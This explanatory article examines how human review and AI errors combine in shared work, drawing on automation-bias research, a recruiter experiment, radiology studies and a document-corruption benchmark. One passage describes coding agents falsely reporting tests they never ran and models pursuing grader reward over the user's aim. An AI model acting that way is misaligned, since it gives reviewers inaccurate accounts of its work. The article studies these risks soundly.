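# Human Carelessness and AI Errors in Work Made with AI

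## Shared work, review and the sources of error

When people work with AI systems, the system often produces a draft, and a person reads it and decides whether to use it. Programmers work this way with code, lawyers with court filings, and doctors with replies to patients. Mistakes in the finished work can come from either the system or the person, and a person who has grown used to good drafts may read them less closely. Research on these mistakes draws on studies of AI systems and on a much older literature about pilots, plant operators and others who supervise automatic equipment.

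### A billing function that ignores refunds

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built around short programming tasks. In one task, a business keeps a list of its members' charges, refunds and cancellations. A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program files by itself, for a function that calculates what each member owes. The function should subtract refunds from the total and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version treats refunds like cancellations and leaves them out too.

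If A is the sum of a member's approved charges and R is the sum of that member's refunds, the correct total is A − R. The faulty function returns A, so it overcharges the member by R. When R is zero the two answers agree, so any test without a refund will pass, however many charges and cancellations it contains. A test with one $60 charge and one $60 refund for the same member would expose the fault, because the total should be 0 and the function returns 60.

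No one used the experiment's code outside the laboratory. Suppose instead that the programmer sees the supplied test pass and approves the function, and the business starts using it to send bills. Members would then get bills for charges that had already been refunded.

The function has become a *shared artifact*, a piece of work that people other than its makers rely on. Codebases, court filings, medical messages and reports are also shared artifacts. The programmer is the *reviewer*, the person who checks an AI draft and approves, edits or rejects it. The refund fault is an *escaped error*, a mistake that is still in the work after review. It is also a *silent defect* because it triggers no warning and passes the checks supplied with the work. For contrast, Dissanayake and colleagues wrote a second faulty version of the function. It returned an empty result and failed the checks, and a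 comment beside the failed checks pointed to the problem.

Both faults were *seeded errors*, which someone planted to test or sustain a reviewer's attention. Seeding makes it possible to measure a reviewer's *miss rate*, the share of the errors in a draft that the reviewer fails to catch. In ordinary work nobody can calculate this share, because nobody knows how many errors went unfound. A reviewer who catches seven of ten planted errors has a miss rate of 30 percent for those ten, but might have a much higher rate for ten subtler ones.

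### Four routes to the same wrong bill

When the complaints come in, the business will want to know what happened, and the wrong bill by itself fits several histories.

The AI may have introduced the mistake. The programmer's instructions said to subtract refunds, and the agent wrote code that ignored them.

The person may also have given a wrong or incomplete instruction. If the programmer asked for the sum of approved charges and told the agent to skip everything else, the code does what the programmer asked, but the bill is still wrong. Such errors are much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators working by hand often see the result of a slip within seconds and correct it, whereas people who set up automatic equipment can make the same slips without that feedback. Cases are harder to judge when the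 instructions didn't mention refunds. A competent human programmer might have asked about them, or might have known what a refund does to a bill. It is a matter of judgement how much of that an employer may expect of an agent, and even a perfect log of the conversation would not settle it.

The person may also have added the mistake while editing. In this case, the agent's draft subtracts refunds correctly, but the programmer tidies the code by merging the lines that handle refunds with those that handle cancellations, because both seem to mean that the member does not pay. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they warn that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. A mistake made in an edit after the last check is especially likely to be missed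 because nobody reviews that edit.

Finally, the person may have failed to catch a mistake that they would once have caught. A few years earlier the same programmer would have thought of refunds and tried one, but now the programmer looks at the test result instead. Every error that escapes was introduced somewhere, in the AI's draft, the instructions or the editing, and then missed at least once, so a report that files it under a single cause leaves out part of what happened. *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on health care, describes the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which applies the same idea to accidents in general. In this model, a complex system has several layers of defence, each layer has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. In the billing case, the supplied test was one layer and the programmer was the next, and the holes lined up because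 neither checked refunds.

A *provenance record* is a history of which parts of a work the AI wrote and which a person wrote or changed. It can show whether the agent or the programmer wrote the line of code that drops refunds. If it includes the programmer's instructions, it also shows what the programmer asked for. It is much harder to find out how closely the programmer read the line.

### Complacency and bias

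Two terms from the study of automation describe what may have gone wrong in the programmer's reading. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely because it usually works. *Automation bias* is giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, and so following its wrong advice or missing problems it didn't flag.

A programmer is complacent if, after her agent has delivered twenty good functions in a row, she sees the twenty-first pass its test and moves on without reading the part about refunds. If she does read that part, finds it odd and decides that the agent must have had a reason, she has looked closely enough but deferred too much to the agent's work.

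*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition of automation bias from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or a rule of thumb that takes the place of looking. The definition covers two kinds of mistake. A person makes an *error of commission* by following automated output that is wrong, and an *error of omission* by failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. In programming, Spinellis (2026) writes in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, accepting a routine that duplicates an existing one is an error of commission, and overlooking a missing test is an error of omission.

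In the billing function example, whether the programmer's error is one of commission or omission depends on which automated system is considered. It is commission with respect to the agent, because the programmer followed its wrong output, and omission with respect to the test, because the programmer overlooked a fault that the test had not flagged. Anyone who counts such errors has to specify which system they mean.

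Complacency and bias also overlap, since a person who has stopped checking will miss whatever the system does not flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. On their account, complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the situation of a programmer who has six more changes waiting for approval.

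Complacency is easier to define than to prove. SKYbrary, a reference site on aviation safety, records the objection that observers are complacent only if they check something less often than is optimal, and that the optimal rate is very difficult to determine. A missed error alone doesn't prove complacency, because someone who samples the agent's work at a sensible rate will still let some errors through.

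*Cognitive forcing* is an interface rule that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. For the billing function, the screen might block approval until the programmer types the total they expect for a member with one $60 charge and one $60 refund. The programmer types zero, the function returns 60, and the mismatch reveals the fault. But the rule depends on someone having thought to ask about refunds. A question about cancellations would have taken just as much thought and missed the fault.

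### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated as much as they could, partly because they regarded the human operator as unreliable. They left the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Both tasks require skill, but the operator no longer did the routine work that used to maintain it. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire only by acting and seeing what follows. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of staff would not have those skills.

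Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm lacks that understanding. Making the operator keep a log does not provide it, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Much of this applies to the billing function. A programmer who writes it by hand has to decide what to do with a refund, because the code will not exist until they do. Spinellis describes this as a control gate built into ordinary programming, because people who do not understand the code cannot get far in changing it. When a person reviews an AI's change that has already passed its tests, that gate is gone, and the reviewer has no objective way to know whether they understand the change or only feel that they do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*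 (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument directly to AI agents. It adds that guidelines and on-screen messages keep telling users to double-check the output, while the products almost entirely lack effective ways to do so.

The parallel is limited because Bainbridge worried most about people who must act within seconds or minutes, and conceded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. A code reviewer can usually take an afternoon if the employer allows it. But one of the paper's design rules, that automatic systems should fail obviously, still applies. The version of the billing function that returned an empty result followed this rule, unlike the version that ignored refunds.

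Lost practice is also a different problem from inattention. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes between an expert who has lost track of what is going on, a person who defers to the automated aid, and a reviewer whose ability to check has faded. All three might approve the refund fault. A briefing on the billing rules would help the expert but do little for the person who defers. The reviewer needs practice, because extra vigilance won't make up for the lost skill.

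### The comparison with work done without AI

People working without AI also write billing functions that don't handle refunds. Spinellis lists fourteen ways a programmer can err, from simple slips to overconfidence and ambiguous specifications, and none requires an AI. *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) describes a different mix of defects in human-written code than in AI-generated code. People also miss mistakes in their colleagues' work. An error in work made with AI is therefore weak evidence about what the AI changed. To judge the AI's effect, one has to estimate how many errors, and of what kind, similar people would have left in the same work without it.

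*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* includes that comparison in its experiment. Its 120 participants, students in the last two years of a medical degree, prescribed medicines for nine simulated cases. Software that warns of prescribing errors gave correct advice in some cases and incorrect advice in others, and in the remaining cases the students had no such software. A student who misses a dangerous prescription when the software gives no warning may have relied on the software, or may not have known that the prescription was dangerous. The rate at which students miss such errors without the software shows how much of the problem is due to lack of knowledge.

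One could run two comparisons on the billing function. The first would count the errors that reach customers when programmers work with an agent and when they work without it. The second would give the same faulty function to reviewers who have worked with an agent for a year and to reviewers who have not, and compare their miss rates. Only the second comparison bears on the claim that people have stopped catching errors they would once have caught. The two comparisons can also give opposite results. If the drafts made with the agent contain few enough errors, fewer can reach customers even though reviewers miss a larger share of them.

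Sometimes there is no unaided version of the work to compare with. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding agents may let people produce programs that they cannot evaluate on their own. A beginner who could not have written the billing function alone has no unaided error rate. The realistic alternative may have been a hired programmer, a spreadsheet, or no function at all, and each would give a different standard for comparison.

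### What the word "carelessness" assumes

If the business finds that its programmer spent ten seconds on the function before approving it, many people would call that careless. Reason (2000) associates the word with the "person approach" to error, which attributes accidents to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or negligence in the people closest to them, and tries to make those people behave more uniformly. His alternative, the "system approach", assumes that all people are fallible and looks at their working conditions. The word "complacency" raises the same problem. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, objected that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when poor system design may be at fault.

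Skimming can be a sensible way to save time, since some mistakes are easy to fix. It can also be a failure of duty when the reviewer owes someone a careful reading. People don't always choose to skim. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of AI. One knew that they were not checking low-priority work and called it "more of a discipline problem" than one of awareness. Another said that when they were really busy, they might not even realize they were doing it.

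Ten seconds of reading fits all of these descriptions. To choose between them, we would need to know what the function was for, how much time the employer allowed, whether anyone else would look at the bills before they went out, and what the programmer believed about the test. Participants in the experiment were told that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality. A programmer who is told this and still stops once the test passes has less excuse than one whose employer called the test complete.

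## How AI reliability and human attention combine

A programmer who approves an agent's work after ten seconds does little harm if the agent almost never makes mistakes, but lets many through if it makes them often. The harm depends on both the AI's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer misses. The two are linked, because people tend to check a system's work less closely when it is usually right. A more reliable AI can therefore leave its users with more errors than a less reliable one did, though only under fairly narrow conditions.

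### Counting escaped errors

For a piece of work made up of many separate statements,

escaped errors = (number of statements × AI error rate × miss rate) + errors people add.

The last term covers mistakes that people introduce themselves and nobody catches. The following example uses invented figures and sets that term to zero for now. A weaker AI drafts a report of 100 statements and gets 10 of them wrong. The reviewer misses 20 percent of the errors, so 2 remain. A better AI gets only 4 statements wrong, but the reviewer now misses 60 percent of the errors, so on average 2.4 remain.

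The AI's and the reviewer's shares of that change depend on which one changes first. If the AI improves while the reviewer still misses 20 percent of errors, escaped errors fall from 2 to 0.8, and looser review then raises them to 2.4, so the AI removes 1.2 errors and the reviewer adds 1.6. If the review loosens first, escaped errors rise from 2 to 6, and the better AI then lowers them to 2.4, so the reviewer adds 4 errors and the AI removes 3.6. There is no reason to prefer either order, so it is reasonable to average the two. On average, the better AI removes 2.4 errors and the looser review adds 2.8, a net increase of 0.4.

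In general, if people add no errors of their own, a more reliable AI leads to worse work when their miss rate rises by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls. Here the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 and the miss rate tripled. At a miss rate of 50 percent, the two changes would have cancelled out.

The damage is also limited, because a reviewer can't miss more errors than the AI makes. If the better AI got only 1 statement in 100 wrong, the reviewer could approve the report unread and still let through fewer errors than the 2 they missed before.

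A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer has become careless. Suppose the weaker AI makes 10 errors, 6 obvious and 4 subtle, and the reviewer catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, for a miss rate of 20 percent. If the better AI makes only the 4 subtle errors and the reviewer works as before, 2 still escape, but the miss rate is now 50 percent. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object to the term "over-reliance" because several mechanisms can lead people to miss what a computer aid failed to flag, and a remedy aimed at excessive trust will not address all of them.

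### When checking pays

One reason attention might fall is that checking stops being worth the trouble. Checking a statement pays when

chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × loss from the error > cost of checking.

In the invented example, suppose a careful check takes $5 of the reviewer's time and finds 80 percent of errors, and each missed error costs someone $1,000. A check is then worth $80 per statement with the weaker AI (0.10 × 0.8 × $1,000) and $32 with the better one. Both are well above $5, so the people who use the report would want every statement checked.

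But suppose the reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a damaged reputation, and the report's users bear the rest. A check is then worth $8 to the reviewer with the weaker AI and $3.20 with the better one. A reviewer who weighs only their own costs will check the weaker AI's statements but not the better AI's.

Skipping even some of the checks is expensive for users. A reviewer who checks half of the better AI's statements with full care catches 40 percent of its errors and misses 60 percent, as in the example. This saves $250 of the reviewer's time but lets through 1.6 more errors than full checking would, at a cost of $1,600. The reviewer bears only $160 of that cost and so comes out $90 ahead, while everyone else loses $1,440.

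With these numbers, checking stops being worthwhile for the reviewer alone once the AI's error rate drops below 6.25 percent. For the reviewer and users together, it stays worthwhile until the rate drops below 0.625 percent. Below that rate, skipping the check is sensible rather than careless.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In practice, reviewers have to estimate it, largely from the errors they have found, and those who rarely check will find few. A reviewer who has wrongly concluded that the AI is safe may get no contrary evidence until a user complains.

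### Dell'Acqua's model

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Dell’Acqua, formalizes similar reasoning in a model of hiring. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good, and a share p of all candidates are. An algorithm with precision a gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have density a·sᵃ⁻¹, and the others' have density a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and the others' near 0.

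Having seen the score, the recruiter works out by Bayes' rule the probability that the candidate is good:

P = sᵃ⁻¹p / (sᵃ⁻¹p + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)).

The recruiter can then follow the algorithm or investigate. A correct decision is worth 1. Investigating always gives the right answer but reduces the payoff by C, which is between 0 and ½. The recruiter investigates only if P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1 and P is 0.95, for example, following the algorithm is worth 0.95 and investigating is worth 0.90, so the recruiter follows the algorithm and is wrong one time in twenty.

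A more precise algorithm produces more scores that look decisive, so the recruiter investigates less often. If the score is useless, the recruiter investigates everyone, provided that the mix of candidates leaves real doubt, and no errors remain. A perfect score also leaves no errors. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes follows a wrong score. Dell'Acqua concludes that as the algorithm becomes more precise, the accuracy of the final decisions first falls and then rises, in a U shape.

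How much this matters depends on C. The table shows the share of final decisions that are wrong when half the candidates are good, calculated from the model's equations.

| Algorithm's accuracy on its own | C = 0.1 | C = 0.2 | C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| 75% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 87.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| 94% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

When investigating takes little effort, replacing a 75 percent reliable algorithm with an 87.5 percent reliable one makes a recruiter's decisions worse. When investigating takes a lot of effort, the same change improves them, because the recruiter was already relying heavily on the weaker algorithm and had less attention to withdraw.

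The recruiter gains from the better algorithm even where the decisions get worse. At C = 0.1, the recruiter investigates 80 of 100 candidates with the 75 percent algorithm and about 41 with the 87.5 percent one. The combined loss from effort and wrong decisions falls from the equivalent of 9.0 correct decisions to 5.6. The extra mistakes mainly hurt people who rely on the decisions but don't do the investigating.

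This result depends heavily on the assumption that investigation always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and expects a J-shaped curve without it. The assumption also leads to a second theorem, that people who underrate an algorithm make better decisions with it, because in the model their extra checking can never do harm.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

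To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to judge 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured adults' numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

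Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three received recommendations that were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, with the figure included in their instructions. The 85 percent algorithm was the best that roughly 400 software engineers had produced in an earlier experiment, and the 75 percent one combined two middling entries. The recruiters practised on twelve applications with feedback, the first four without AI, and then judged 32 without feedback. The main analysis excludes 19 people who failed an attention check, leaving 5,184 decisions.

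Recruiters without AI were right 72.3 percent of the time. After adjustment for the recruiters' characteristics, the 75 percent algorithm raised that by 3.1 percentage points, the 85 percent algorithm by 2.1 points and the near-perfect one by 12.5 points. The one-point gap between the two imperfect algorithms could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence that the weaker one helped more is stronger on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. The average without AI was 7.08, and the 75 percent algorithm added 0.29 while the 85 percent algorithm added 0.08. The p-value for that difference was 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

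The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters without AI and those with the 85 percent algorithm both spent about 20 seconds on an application, while those with the 75 percent algorithm spent about 10 seconds longer. So recruiters with the better algorithm don't seem to have been less attentive than people working alone. The gap arose because a visibly fallible algorithm made people slow down. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by the number of clicks recruiters made to open parts of an application, but this did not differ reliably.

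Some retellings claim more than these results show. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", a description that fits the time measurements better than the accuracy measurements.

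Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters with the better algorithm read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the weaker one read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the algorithm's quality from that of its description. If the description caused the differences, an employer could keep the better algorithm and describe it more modestly. Collins expects that the difference in time would replicate but doubts that the difference in accuracy would.

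### When the reviewer knows less than the AI

Applying the escaped-error formula to these results also shows that the recruiters added errors of their own. If the recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm had always followed it, about 15 of every 100 decisions would have been wrong, but about 26 were. Even if they caught none of the algorithm's mistakes, they must have added about 11 by overruling correct advice. With the near-perfect algorithm, about 15 of every 100 decisions were wrong, and the recruiters had added nearly all of those errors.

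Experience did not protect recruiters against this. The near-perfect algorithm raised accuracy by 16.8 points among recruiters with little experience in the field, but by only 10.9 among experienced ones. Dell'Acqua argues that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped them with the weak algorithm and hurt them with the near-perfect one. This is the reverse of his second theorem, in which distrust of the algorithm never does harm.

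The theorem does not hold here because investigating an application did not reveal the right answer. A résumé contains limited information about a person's mathematical ability, and reading it for another ten seconds cannot add more. Collins concludes from the same figures that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable where the algorithm's accuracy is well established. One reason to keep a person involved, according to Dell'Acqua, is that applicants can tailor their résumés to get past the software.

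The model fits some other kinds of review better than it fits its own experiment. A programmer who tests the billing function with a refund finds out whether it handles refunds, and a lawyer who looks up a cited case finds out whether it exists. In such work, extra checking is much less likely to introduce errors, so a decline in attention leads more directly to missed errors.

### Experiments with automatic monitors

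Psychologists studied the same trade-off in simulated cockpits long before anyone reviewed text written by AI. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four meters for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and participants had to catch any that the system missed. The system caught 14 of the 16 in every block for some participants, caught 9 for others, and alternated between the two levels for the rest.

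*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people in all watched meters for faults that an automated system missed. When the system's reliability alternated between high and low, people soon caught more than 80 percent of these faults. When its reliability was constant, they caught far fewer, and they did not fully recover even when the automation stopped working altogether near the end. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes, and it disappeared when watching the meters was the only task. The researchers suggest that people who see the same performance block after block form a fixed opinion of it early on. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices are subject to this kind of complacency, and simple practice does not cure it.

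These results fit Dell'Acqua's model only in part. Attention did fall when people had other things to do, as expected if checking takes effort. But among people whose automation had constant reliability, the 1992 report found no significant difference in detection between those whose automation caught 14 faults and those whose automation caught 9. If both groups missed the same share of the faults left to them, two-sevenths as many faults got through with the more reliable system, and the final result kept the full benefit of the better automation. The groups were small, though, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

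In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automatic aid on identical events. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was right on 88 of 100 events, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

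Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events without an announcement (errors of omission), while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. In a second experiment, 144 students made an average of 1.85 errors of omission and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions, and working in pairs did not help.

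Still, the students with the aid did better overall in the first experiment, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events, assuming people kept treating it the same way.

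The students thought that the aid gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors very well. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was stronger for following wrong instructions (0.66) than for omissions (0.44). This is consistent with the case of the reviewer who skips checks because someone else will bear most of the loss, but the students were taking part for course credit and had little to lose.

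### Rare errors and the break-even point

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

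Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1 percent of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 added cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. The cancers were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference. But the setting also changed, from a clinic to an experiment that the radiologists knew about.

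The reason people miss rare targets is less clear. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that haste explained much of the effect in their version of the task. Participants looked for tools among other objects. When 2 percent of images contained a tool, they missed 31 percent of the tools, but only 10 percent if they could press a key to correct their previous answer. Many had noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains errors in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

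In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. When no target was present, people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer. This is a reason for caution about Dell'Acqua's time measurements, because a recruiter can look at a résumé for 30 seconds while thinking about something else.

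Incentives make some difference. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when rewards were equal, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Even a reviewer who bears the full loss from any missed error might therefore miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer.

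In most of these experiments, the miss rate rose by a much smaller factor than the number of targets fell, so people missed fewer targets in total. In Wolfe's experiment, going from a target in 10 percent of images to a target in 1 percent roughly doubled the miss rate, but missed targets still fell from 1.6 to 0.3 per 100 images. For the radiologists, missed cancers fell from 6 to about 0.3 per 100 cases. If reviewers of AI drafts respond to rare errors in the same way, a more accurate AI will usually leave fewer errors in the finished work, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

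When errors become extremely rare, the drop in their number may outweigh the drop in human attention by a smaller margin. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They missed 8 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and 73 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The miss rate was about nine times as high for items that were at least six or seven times as rare, so the total number of misses could have risen or fallen. But a miss rate of 73 percent can't rise much further. If a reviewer already misses 73 percent of an AI's errors, a new model that makes 30 percent fewer errors will reduce the number that go unnoticed, even if the reviewer stops reading altogether.

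## Mistakes AI systems introduce into documents and code

The share of an AI's errors that a reviewer misses depends partly on the kind of error. A reviewer can find some errors by looking up a name or running a program. Others leave nothing on the page to look up, so a reviewer can find them only by comparing the draft with something else or by knowing what it should contain.

### Errors by how hard they are to see

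Suppose the business with the faulty billing function also uses an AI system to write its refund policy, and the draft cites a consumer regulation that does not exist. Invented facts and sources are usually called *hallucinations*. They look like real ones, but a reviewer can catch this one by searching for the regulation. Fabricated citations have still reached courts and paying clients, so people don't always make even easy checks. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, traces hallucinations to the way developers grade models. If a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, a model scores best by attempting every question.

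A false report of success takes a little more work to catch. A coding agent might report that it tested the billing function with a refund when it ran no such test. To find out, the reviewer has to check the record of what the agent did or run the test again, and a reviewer in a hurry may read only the report. Training could encourage false reports. If a developer rewards a model for satisfying an automatic grader that doesn't check whether the work happened, a convincing report gets the same reward as doing the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measured rate.

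The refund fault itself is harder to find, because the function passes the supplied test. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to catch such faults by grading whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second on it with 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The model also lost marks for code that plainly fails, so the score doesn't show how many faults were silent.

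Silent changes to text that nobody asked the AI to change are even harder to catch. The business might ask for its price list in alphabetical order and get back a sorted list with one $60 charge changed to $80. Every line looks plausible. Software that highlights changes is little help because sorting has moved most of the lines. The reviewer has to check each price against the old list.

An omission gives reviewers no wrong line to check. If the refund policy leaves out the deadline for disputing a charge, only a reviewer who knows about the deadline will notice. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, studied omissions with 64 artificial radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as trapped air pressing on a lung. Four models mentioned the second finding almost every time when told to report everything significant.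 When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent.

The person who wrote the narrow instruction shares the blame for these omissions. People also make similar omissions. Shin cites a study in which 83 percent of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scan. The four models are also old now, and Shin found another leading model that kept reporting dangerous findings when given a narrow task. But newer models still leave things out. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about code because it omitted key facts more often.

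### Why fluent drafts are harder to check

A writer who does not understand a subject, or who is rushing, tends to produce vague sentences and inconsistent terms in the same places as factual mistakes, which gives a colleague reviewing the work some warning. A language model writes grammatical, confident prose whether or not the facts are right, so its reviewers do not get that warning.

An invented example shows how much harder mistakes are to find when clumsy writing doesn't mark them. A colleague's report has 100 paragraphs, of which 10 contain a mistake. Six of those 10 are clumsily written, and so are 9 of the other 90. A reviewer who checks only the 15 clumsy paragraphs finds 6 of the 10 mistakes. If an AI writes a report with the same 10 mistakes but no clumsy paragraphs, a reviewer who slows down only at awkward passages will read straight through it. Checking 15 paragraphs at random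 will find 1.5 mistakes on average, and it will take 60 checks to find an average of 6.

An AI can also hide mistakes that a person made. An employee who misunderstands the rule on cancelled charges might write a muddled paragraph about it and then ask an AI to tidy the wording. The reviewer gets a clear paragraph with the same misunderstanding. Similarly, neat layout and sensible variable names are now much weaker evidence that a programmer took care.

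Some signs of error, such as totals that don't add up or sections that contradict each other, are as visible in fluent text as in clumsy text, but only to someone who is reading for meaning.

### DELEGATE-52

Silent changes are difficult to measure because someone has to know exactly what a document should look like after each edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error, and nobody has to write a reference answer.

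The DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and five to ten edits, each paired with one that reverses it. It also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model does not need, as a real office folder would. A full run is ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip starts from the previous one's output.

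The researchers wrote a program for each domain that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. The *reconstruction score* after k interactions is

RS(k) = similarity(original document, document after k/2 round trips),

where 100 percent means that nothing of substance has changed. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, while rewriting it as 0.2 kg does not. A score of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong, since one wrong quantity can cost a lot. The researchers also tried general-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, but these captured at most 25 percent of the variation in their own scores.

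The 19 models tested lost, on average, half of the content by the end. The table gives the scores of the best three models and three others, with the share of runs that included a *critical failure*, a single round trip that lowered the score by at least ten points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
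| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a user could not have learned from a short trial which one to trust with a long job.

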